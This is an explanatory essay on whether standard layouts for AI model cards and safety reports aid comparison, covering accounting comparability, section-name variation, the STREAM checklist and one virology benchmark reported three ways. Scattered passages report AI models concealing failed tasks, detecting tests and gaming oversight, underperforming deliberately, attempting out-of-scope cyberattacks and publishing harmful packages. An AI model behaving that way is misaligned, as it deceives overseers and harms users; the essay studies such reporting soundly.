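# Standard layouts for AI safety reports: do they make developers comparable or hide their differences?

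## What AI safety reports contain and what it means to compare them

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a document that describes the model, the tests the company ran and the risks it found. Developers call these documents model cards, system cards or safety reports. Each developer mostly follows its own plan, so the documents differ in length, headings, order and choice of tests. Researchers and officials have proposed a fixed format, in which every developer would fill in the same prescribed headings or fields in the same order. Such a format could let readers compare developers or only make the documents look the same, depending on what it prescribes.

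### Model cards, system cards and safety reports

The model card is the oldest of these documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine learning model come with a one- to two-page record of its purpose and performance. (The paper is often dated 2019 because they presented it at a conference that January.) They argued that users learned of a model's faults too late. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, were already in use when researchers showed how much worse they did on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, publish datasheets that give a part's performance under different test conditions.

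The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. One of their sample cards, for a smile detector, lists cartoon effects on photographs among the intended uses, excludes emotion detection, and breaks down four error rates by age and gender. They offered the sections as suggestions that developers could tailor. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, call model cards an industry norm and note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over two million models, most with some documentation.

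A system card covers a model, its safeguards and the product it runs in. Meta presented system cards as a new resource in February 2022, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Meta reasoned that models rarely work alone. The same image classifier may help one product flag harmful posts and another choose which posts to show, and a card about the classifier describes neither product. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 fits this idea, since GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback versions and a router that chose among them. Anthropic uses the name for documents about a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it, according to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an explainer from the AI Research Center. Other developers use "model card" and "system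 card" interchangeably, so readers can learn little about a document's contents from its title.

Documents called "cards" also vary widely in length. Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers, found six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

"Safety report" is the broadest term and covers any document in which a developer sets out its evidence and conclusions about a model's risks. Examples include system cards and the Model Report under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, which accompanies a separate model card, and Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report on Muse Spark are also safety reports. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* includes both reports in its comparison.

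The developer writes all of these documents and, within the limits of a few recent laws, chooses what goes into them. People disagree about who the documents are for. In comments to NTIA, Hugging Face named the prospective user of a model, the Association for Computing Machinery named experts and trained members of the community, Mozilla named regulators starting an investigation, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something an average person could understand. A weapons expert judging a chemistry test needs sample questions and the scoring rule, which a school choosing a chatbot would not read.

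### Five things a standard can fix

"Standardising" a safety report can mean any of the following, and a proposal for one of them need not bring the others.

1. Headings and order. Every report has the same chapters in the same sequence, so a reader knows where to find, say, the tests on cyberattacks.
2. Required fields. Every report contains certain items, such as the model version and the number of test questions. A reporting checklist works at this level: it lists the items and has no rule about where they appear.
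3. Definitions of measures. A reported number counts the same thing everywhere. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, give the example of social media companies counting users. Companies can remove duplicate accounts in different ways, so two counts of "users" may be counts of different things.
4. The test setup. Developers test under the same conditions: model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts, safeguards and scoring rule.
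5. A machine-readable record. Developers store results as data under common labels, so that software can line them up. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes one such record, which joins information about the benchmark, the test run and the model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, but AI companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. EvalEval, which runs an online index of models and test results, tells its users that two scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, may use different portions of the questions or different metrics. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company made ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, open-ended so that it would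 be harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but its scores are not comparable with scores on the original.

An invented case shows how far apart the levels can come. Two developers, Alder and Birch, fill in the same form.

| Field | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Alder 2 | Birch 2 |
| Benchmark | 200 chemistry questions | The same 200 questions |
| Accuracy | 30% | 60% |
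| Conclusion on risk | Low | Low |

The headings match and no field is empty, but the two developers measured accuracy differently. Alder's model answered each question once, and Alder reported the share of answers that were right. Birch's model answered each question ten times, and Birch counted a question as correct if at least one of the ten answers was right. Birch's 60% therefore means that its model gave at least one right answer to 120 questions. Of its 2,000 answers, between 120 and 1,200 were right, which is between 6% and 60%. Alder's model scored 30%, so on Alder's measure Birch's model could be anywhere from a fifth as accurate to twice as accurate. A reader who saw only the form would naturally conclude that Birch's model knows twice as much chemistry, because the form doesn't include enough information to narrow that range.

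The setups differ too. Alder left its safeguards on and scored every refusal as a wrong answer, while Birch switched its safeguards off and gave its model a search engine. Alder's 30% may partly reflect refusals to answer questions that its model could have answered correctly.

These gaps need different fixes. If Birch published all 2,000 answers as data, anyone could recompute its score on Alder's measure. Published data can't fix the difference in setup, because nobody ran Alder's model with the safeguards off. If the layout also required developers to report the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, readers could at least see that the scores are not comparable.

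### Comparability and uniformity

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the accounting rules for American companies. Its Concepts Statement No. 8, a chapter of the *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), defines comparability as the quality that lets users identify and understand similarities and differences among items. The statement adds that comparability is not uniformity, because "like things must look alike and different things must look different". Alder and Birch achieved uniformity by using the same form, but in doing so they made different things look alike.

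Reports can also make like things look different. Two developers might run the same test under the same conditions but give it different names and report it in different chapters. Free-form reports are prone to this, and a common layout would help. FASB also holds that allowing alternative methods for the same thing reduces comparability, which supports those who want tighter rules.

Yet FASB ranks comparability below relevance and faithful representation, because comparable information may still mislead if it does not faithfully represent what it describes. Members of an international accounting board made a similar point when they discussed the shared framework. They thought too much emphasis on comparability sometimes led to incorrect accounting, and they wanted to avoid "contrived uniformity", according to IAS Plus' meeting notes, *Conceptual Framework Phase A*.

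### The argument over a fixed format

The first argument for shared fields is that they make omissions easier to notice. A reader can easily miss that something is absent from a 200-page document the developer designed, but on a form the missing item leaves an empty box. NTIA found that differences between cards make it hard to tell whether a developer is obfuscating or does not know something. Bommasani and colleagues point to social media companies, which choose the contents of their own transparency reports and so can report only what flatters them. They want someone other than the developer to specify a uniform set of indicators. California's legislature similarly called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the findings of its AI law SB 53, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces.

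Shared fields should also make reports less work to read, since a reader learns the layout once. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes a buyer who faces different sections, metrics and risk categories from every vendor and finds comparison "exceedingly difficult". Report writers might benefit too. McCaslin and colleagues point out that these writers work to aggressive commercial schedules, and that a common standard would spare them from deciding what is essential each time.

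Opponents of standard layouts worry that companies will fill them with boilerplate, wording so general that it would fit any developer or model. A company has to write something in every section, and its lawyers will prefer a sentence that caused no trouble last time. This counters the argument that standard layouts expose omissions, because boilerplate hides a gap that an empty section would reveal.

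A second difficulty is that a standard form may have no place for new kinds of findings. Workroom Productions notes that the Claude Mythos Preview card includes the model's responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt and an analysis by a psychologist. A form drafted in June 2024 would probably not have had a field for either. A form can end with an open box for anything else, but then the most surprising results go in the one section that has no shared structure across developers.

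Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) opposes rigid government-imposed standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months, but it supports a legal requirement to publish a system card summarising tests, results and mitigations. Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further, proposing independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous deployments.

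A standard layout may also make different tests look alike. Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading representations of results, intended or not, and they recommended outside audits as well. Bommasani and colleagues favour standard indicators but acknowledge that social media platforms differ so much that each company measures in its own way, which prevents like-for-like comparison. They want developers to state their methods as well as their numbers.

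Some fields escape most of these objections. Perault's *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposes a brief fact sheet with a release date, the date at which the training data ends, supported languages and scores on well-established benchmarks, with some freedom of format. There is only one sensible way to state a release date, but it gives almost no information about risk. Benchmark scores might give more, but they bring back the problem of Alder and Birch. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write a generic card, which agencies and companies would adapt to their needs.

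Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024) discuss the trade-off most fully in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*. They hold that documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, meaning that readers can compare it with other documentation, understand it and act on it, and that its owners keep it up to date. They accept that these aims conflict. A common schema limits customisation and may mean leaving out some information for the sake of comparison. Documents written for a particular audience serve it better but are harder to compare.

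Chmielinski and colleagues propose a small base of information for every model, including its intended use, in a standard form wherever possible, with further requirements that vary by field. Developers of a system that looks for cancer in scans should report sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, because missing a tumour is so dangerous. For a spam filter, overall accuracy may be enough, since losing a legitimate email can be as bad as letting spam through. Chmielinski and colleagues tie comparability to a well-defined format more closely than FASB does, but their format covers the process of documentation as well as its content and presentation.

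That arrangement works where a field has settled on its measures. Tests for dangerous capabilities in the newest models are far less settled, and much of the disagreement is about whether developers can agree on measures and setups before the tests go out of date.

### Prominence

A report can include everything it should and still fail to inform its readers. Completeness is whether the content is there, and prominence is how easily a reader notices it, given its position, size, heading and wording. FASB treats the two separately. A complete depiction includes all the information a user needs to understand the matter, and a neutral one is free of slant, including any emphasis or de-emphasis meant to make users receive the information more favourably.

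Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, discover that their models sometimes conceal a failed task from the user. Alder reports this in the second paragraph of its summary, while Birch reports it on page 170, under "Additional observations". A reviewer working through a checklist would give both full marks. A fixed order could put the finding near the front of both reports if the people who drafted the format had foreseen that kind of finding and given it a place there. If they had not, the finding might end up at the back of both.

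Completeness can make individual results less prominent, because each added page gives readers more to get through before they reach any one result. Chmielinski and colleagues suggest layers, with information "at a glance" for some readers and detail underneath for others. The developer decides what goes in the top layer unless a rule determines this.

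## System cards written without a shared layout, 2025 to 2026

No rule set the layout of the cards that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026, and comparing them took a lot of reading. In September 2026 Campsie and colleagues, who write the newsletter Free Systems, gathered 22 model and system cards along with release pages and evaluation reports, to see whether the most useful parts would fit on a card the size of a Pokémon card. The collection came to roughly 476,000 words, or about 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

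The reported average length of a system card is about 30,700 words. That average can't cover all 22 documents, because 22 cards of that length would come to 675,400 words even without the supporting pages, and the reported total has room for at most 15. The average probably leaves out the shorter documents that developers call model cards. If so, 30,700 words is the length of a typical system card, while the average over all 22 documents is at most 21,600 words.

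### Four obstacles to comparison

Length is one of four obstacles that Campsie and colleagues describe. Another is that the documents serve different purposes. Some consist mostly of capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens, and even two releases with long tables of results can have few tests in common.

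Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the gaps between them become hard to interpret. Switching to a harder benchmark breaks the comparison with older models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI dropped two of its tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file try to take over an AI agent, because recent models had saturated them. For safety tests, though, small differences near the ceiling can matter a great deal. On another prompt-injection test, the model's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

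The last obstacle is that some of the most important properties are the hardest to measure. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes any score a weaker guide to ordinary use. A fixed format would not reduce this problem or saturation, but it could help with the amount of reading and the different purposes that cards serve.

### Five developers side by side

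Developers' safety reports differed greatly in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, counted the pages published with each company's leading model. It counted pages on everyday safety tests, such as those on harmful content, separately from pages on tests of severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

| Developer and model | Total pages | Everyday safety tests | Severe-risk tests |
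|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 122 | 10.5 | 36 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 7 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | None | None |

Meta's single page on severe risks contained no quantitative results. Google first published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called the card "meager".

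By autumn 2026, Google's safety documents had become as long as Anthropic's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is 212 pages long. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google issued a 14-page model card for that model and a separate 217-page safety report. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card as a web page with no page numbers. Meta switched to a separate safety report for Muse Spark.

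xAI had started publishing cards as well. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with extensive documentation, which is true only if "extensive" rules out several earlier cards. One of these is xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, which the company titled a system card and then called a model card in the introduction.

The documents take up their subjects in different orders. The table gives the parts in order from the front, after any introduction.

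| Document | Parts, in order from the front |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Severe risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, agents, alignment, model welfare, general capabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Safety overview, training, internal deployment, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon safety report | Mitigations, misuse, safeguards against misuse, loss of control |
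| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Malicious use, loss of control, dual-use capabilities |

The tests on cyberattacks appear on page 45 of Anthropic's card, on page 33 of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and in the second part of xAI's last chapter. A fixed order would spare readers from searching for them, though a contents page or a search box also saves much of that effort.

The space each developer gives to capability and to safety is harder to measure. Anthropic devotes 40 of its 212 pages, or 19%, to general capabilities, and puts them near the end. It gives 49 pages to alignment (whether the model deceives people or works around its limits) and 27 to model welfare (whether the model itself might be badly off). Google puts its benchmark results in the short model card and uses the long report for safety. OpenAI opens with the seven "most important things to know",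 all about safety.

These shares partly reflect how each company categorizes its tests. Anthropic reports tests of the model's biology skills in two places, first as a weapons risk and then, about 170 pages later, as a life sciences capability. Google DeepMind puts its weapons tests under misuse, while xAI puts its own under dual-use capabilities, meaning skills with both harmful and harmless uses. A count of "capability pages" would therefore show a difference in emphasis between Google DeepMind and xAI even if they had run the same tests.

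The layout can also change within one company. In the September card, OpenAI followed its safety overview with a section on training data. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the November card for GPT-6.2 Astra section by section, shows that the second section there is the assessment under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI also warns in the September card that scores from its older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A standard order of headings across companies would not solve that problem.

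Developers also edit cards after publication, so anyone comparing two cards needs to know which version of each they have. Within four weeks of publication, OpenAI had corrected its model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding a misconfigured test, and had added appendices on two further models and a line of always-on agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 appeared on June 9, and two days later the company corrected charts in three sections that were labeled with the wrong version of the model. Both companies list these changes in a log at the front of the card.

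Google's short model cards come closest to a fixed format, though only within one company. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than 50 of them and describes them as "simple, structured overviews". The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card has fields for the model it builds on and the inputs it accepts, which are easy to fill in and compare. The fields on risk are less informative, and two entries on the Gemini 4 Argon card are the boilerplate that opponents of fixed formats expect. According to Mowshowitz, the limitations on that card are the general ones of frontier models, such as hallucinations, plus occasional slowdowns and timeouts. The card also reports that red-team results, from testers who try to make the model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds".

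### One subject under 97 names

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, measured how much section names vary across a set of model documents. They used approximate text matching to group names that meant the same thing. They found 947 different names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

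The sample mixes documents for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) with 100 cards from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. The 947 names are therefore poor evidence of how much the largest developers differ. The total also depends on how finely authors divide their text. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published later, lists about 175 headings in its table of contents, many of which are just the names of individual tests.

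The 97 labels for usage are better evidence for a common layout, because here the same kind of information looks different for no good reason. Agreeing on one label would cost developers almost nothing and would let software find the passage. The frontier documents in the sample also differ in substance, however. As Mamirov and colleagues describe them, Meta's stresses environmental footprint and ways of shrinking the model, xAI's concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, and OpenAI's has the most extensive safety tests, including red-teaming by several outside organisations. New headings would not make up for tests that a company never ran. (Mamirov and colleagues also score each developer for completeness, which raises separate questions.)

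### Sections that one developer added first

Without a shared layout, a developer can add a section as soon as it finds something new. The clearest success is the alignment assessment of about 30 pages that Anthropic included in its Claude 4 card in May 2025. It covered deception, hidden goals, self-preservation and deliberate underperformance on tests, and the Future of Life Institute called it the first comprehensive alignment assessment in the industry. At the time, OpenAI relied on an outside group, Apollo Research, for the scheming tests in its o3 card, and Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to evade oversight but not its tendency to do so.

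Within a year and a half, OpenAI and Google both had something similar, though no rule required it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has an alignment section with a new suite of tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has an "Alignment Assessment" that begins on page 90 and covers cheating and overreach. The two companies may have followed Anthropic, or they may have found the same reasons to worry in their own models.

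Model welfare assessments have not spread in the same way. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed five frontier documents in late 2025 and mention welfare assessments only in Anthropic's. By September 2026 Anthropic's assessment included interviews with the model about its circumstances, while none of OpenAI's seven headline findings concerned welfare. A compulsory heading would encourage boilerplate from developers who consider the question meaningless, but without it, only one developer assesses welfare and readers have nothing to compare its work with.

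Without a shared layout, it is harder to compare what developers report about models that think about their own tests, because the terms and the placement differ from card to card. OpenAI's September card has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The section also covers "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. Anthropic reports on "verbalized grader awareness" in a review of training data. Google DeepMind discusses "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

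These three passages cover closely related behaviour under different names and in different places. They may also measure different things, but readers can't tell from the headings. A shared heading would at least bring the passages together. But six days after publication, OpenAI renamed and revised its own section, removing a chart it thought confusing and adding examples. If a committee had settled the term at the start of September, it would have standardised a version that OpenAI soon dropped.

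Some new sections are much narrower. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That card has a section on attempted cyberattacks outside the scope of a task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 adds a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries where programmers download code. No general template would have a field for this, and it would be strange to require one of every developer. A template could instead ask for any harmful behaviour that the developer had not reported before, and leave the details to the company.

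### Whether longer cards are more open

Length was only a rough guide to openness in the 2025 documents. Anthropic's 122-page card included more than ten tests on biological and chemical weapons, with human and AI results for comparison, while Meta's much shorter card mentioned expert-designed tests without giving details. But a 22-page technical report on R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek contained no safety tests, and Google's 17-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro included about ten pages on safety.

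Page counts are even less useful among the very long documents. Mowshowitz welcomed Google's 217 pages but found them frustrating to read, because many scores weren't explained well enough to show what they meant. Google also compared Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and Mowshowitz thought it picked whichever made the new model look better. This is one reader's judgement, but anyone with the report can check it. A rule that fixed the comparison model in advance would prevent such selection without lengthening the report.

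A card can also get shorter without the developer becoming more secretive. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, whose author admits to skipping parts of it. The September card was about a third shorter. Only three of its pages cover the overall risk from misalignment, because they update an argument that Anthropic had set out in a separate risk report in August. Most of the argument is in that report, so counting only the card's pages would miss it. Anthropic also used this method of updating an earlier argument in November. Mowshowitz likes the approach but worries that a series of small updates could keep an old argument in use after it has stopped being convincing.

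Samadi proposes testing whether an outside reader can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This is a better test than length, because a card can be candid and detailed and still fail it. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's November card fails it on biology. In two trials with 16 participants each, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its next risk threshold, and Mowshowitz could not tell what result would have put the model above it.

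The same card gives readers more information about AI research. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company judged that its use of the model had not caused one. It estimated the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave a speed-up of two times or more. Mowshowitz argued from these figures that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold. He could contest the company's judgement because the card included both the threshold and the interval, which take up a few lines. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

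## One virology test reported in three ways

Even when developers report the same test, readers may be unable to compare the results. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory experiments. Developers treat the scores as one sign of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Three companies reported results on some version of the test in spring 2025: OpenAI in April for o3, Anthropic in May for Claude Opus 4, and Google in June for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

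### How an easier format hid a gain

According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company asked its models to pick a single answer to each of 350 questions. The new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 looked no better at this kind of problem.

SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which a question can have several correct answers and the model must select all of them and none of the wrong ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored much higher. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, put the two pairs of scores side by side.

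| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's run) | 59% | 59% |
| Select every correct answer (SecureBio's run) | 35% | 44% |

A model can pick a single correct answer by ranking one statement above the others, even if it is quite wrong about the rest. To select every correct answer, it has to judge each statement separately, and one mistake makes the whole response wrong. If o3 had mainly become better at rejecting plausible wrong answers, the single-answer version could easily have failed to show that improvement.

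The harder version also magnifies small improvements. Suppose every question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. If it is right about 81% of statements, it gets all five right 35% of the time (0.81^5). At 85%, it does so 44% of the time, so a four-point improvement on single statements becomes a nine-point improvement on the test. Real judgements aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how two models could have similar scores on one format and clearly different scores on the other.

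Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, even at 59%. McCaslin and colleagues cite biology benchmarks on which scores levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or answer keys. Chance may also have played a part. With 350 questions, a score of 59% has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, treating the questions as a sample of all those SecureBio might have asked. A real gain of two or three points could therefore go undetected. The nine-point gap on the harder version is less likely to be luck, since the margin of error on the difference is about seven and a half points, or less if the two models tend to miss the same questions.

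Besides the format, the questions and the organisation running the models changed between the two runs. OpenAI and Google both used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. To isolate the effect of the format, someone would have to run both versions on the same questions under the same conditions. The format is still the most likely explanation for most of the difference, because the questions changed only slightly and both models' scores fell a long way.

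OpenAI named the format it used. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI was not departing from a recommended method. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI explained in two sentences that its earlier cards had used the single-answer version and that it was switching formats on SecureBio's advice. Without that explanation, a reader comparing the two cards would have seen o3's score drop from 59% to 42% in four months for no apparent reason.

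Anyone who looks up the scores today can be misled in the same way. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the harder version of the test. That is seven points below o3's original 59%, but it was the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and the model outscored every human expert who had taken the test.

### What each report left out

Of the three companies, only Anthropic used the harder version in spring 2025. The companies also gave readers different help in interpreting the scores.

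| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | One correct answer | All correct answers | One correct answer |
| Human score for comparison | 40% | 22.1% | None |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |

A confidence interval gives the range within which the true score plausibly lies, so readers of Google's report could judge whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had really improved on earlier Gemini models. However, they could not tell whether any of those models matched an expert. Readers of the other two reports knew that the models beat the human score, but not how much of the difference between two models was noise. OpenAI described in a general passage how it calculates 95% intervals, but Reed and colleagues found no labelled intervals on this result.

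Nobody could safely fill these gaps by combining the reports. Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart with expert scores from published papers and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is far more informative than one with earlier Gemini models. For the virology test, though, they compared expert scores from the harder version with a model score from the easier one, as they acknowledge under the chart. OpenAI's figure for people on the easier version was 40%, almost 18 points higher than the 22.1% on the harder one. Using the expert score from the harder version therefore probably makes Gemini's lead look much larger than it was.

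How far ahead of people a model seems to be depends on which version of the test is used. o3 scored about one and a half times the human average on the easier version, and twice the 22.1% human score that Anthropic quotes from SecureBio's paper on the harder one.

Anthropic calls the 22.1% the experts' average, while OpenAI calls it their median in the GPT-5 card. A table of SecureBio's own results in the same card gives 22.6% and notes that the experts answered subsets of questions tailored to them. The models had to answer every question, so the experts had an advantage that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned beside the 22.1%. OpenAI called its April figure an average "human baseline" without saying who the humans were.

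Anthropic also explained how it interpreted the test. Claude Opus 4 passed the threshold, which Anthropic had set at the expert average, but the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed it too, and Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated. Without that explanation, a reader might have mistaken Claude Opus 4's score for an alarming new result.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting checklist for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, in August 2025 to deal with gaps like these. Two of its eight authors work at SecureBio. The group took medicine's reporting checklists as one precedent and collected feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

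The first version has 28 criteria in six categories. Elicitation, in the third category, means getting a model to perform at its best, for instance through prompts, tools or repeated attempts.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key |
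| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum score; a measure of uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and how long they had |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion on risk; the evidence that would have changed it |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automated grader, and a multiple-choice test needs neither.

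Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details. A report earns half a point for providing the minimum and a full point if it also provides all or most of the further details. For the answer format, the minimum is to state which format the test used, as OpenAI did for o3. To earn the full point, a developer that departs from the recommended format or scoring must also say so and briefly justify the change.

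McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it hard for companies to answer with boilerplate. They asked whether the question writers had experience in the field and whether someone checked the answer key independently. They avoided vaguer questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because almost any sentence would answer them. A company can still answer the specific questions badly, but it can't reuse a sentence that would fit any model.

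A developer loses no marks for leaving out details that might help an attacker or expose a proprietary method if it confirms in the report that it gave those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them. The developer can also black out the sensitive parts of sample questions, provided that readers can still tell how hard the questions are.

This is a sensible compromise for judging one report, but it is less useful for comparing developers. If two developers withhold their elicitation methods and each obtains a statement from an outside institute that its method was adequate, readers still can't tell whether one tried ten times as hard as the other.

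The information must also appear in the report itself. Human scores for the virology test were available in SecureBio's paper, but a report that omitted them would still fail the criterion, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place. Such a rule would fit badly with the short updates that Anthropic published in autumn 2026, in which most of the argument about misalignment was in an earlier document. (STREAM doesn't cover misalignment, so the conflict would arise only if someone extended it.)

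STREAM does not require a particular layout. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template with sentences to complete, but say developers can change it or use their own structure. A reader with the checklist knows what to look for but still has to search each report for it.

### Grading the three reports

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reports. They chose companies that had promised to test for these risks and had published enough to grade. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to assess, so the sample is unusually good. All three reports came out before the checklist, so the results describe what developers did without it.

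They graded each chemical or biological benchmark separately on the first five categories and each report as a whole on the sixth. Two of them graded most of the tests independently, then all three met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
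|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

OpenAI documented its two figures unevenly within a single report. The 11 came from ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI had made open-ended. OpenAI explained that change clearly and said that its human baseline came from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. For the virology result on the same page, it did not describe the people behind the 40% in this way.

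The reports did much better together than any one did alone. Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully satisfied by at least one. Reed and colleagues call this "low hanging fruit", since each company could improve by copying what a competitor already publishes. Google could have added expert scores from existing papers in a few lines, and the other two could have labelled their confidence intervals.

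No report met the remaining seven criteria. In particular, Reed and colleagues note that no company gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic used a set of 33 questions that outsiders could not look up, and readers could not tell from its description whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning. Developers may fear that a published question will leak into training data or reveal something dangerous. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one partly redacted question carries little of either risk.

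A company will find it harder to say which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic gave a threshold for most of its tests but no rule for combining them, and a company that weighs all the evidence together may not have such a rule. Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results that would have pointed to a higher risk, which the company could later revise. In November 2026, Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Anthropic's biology trials, so the gap has persisted through several generations of models.

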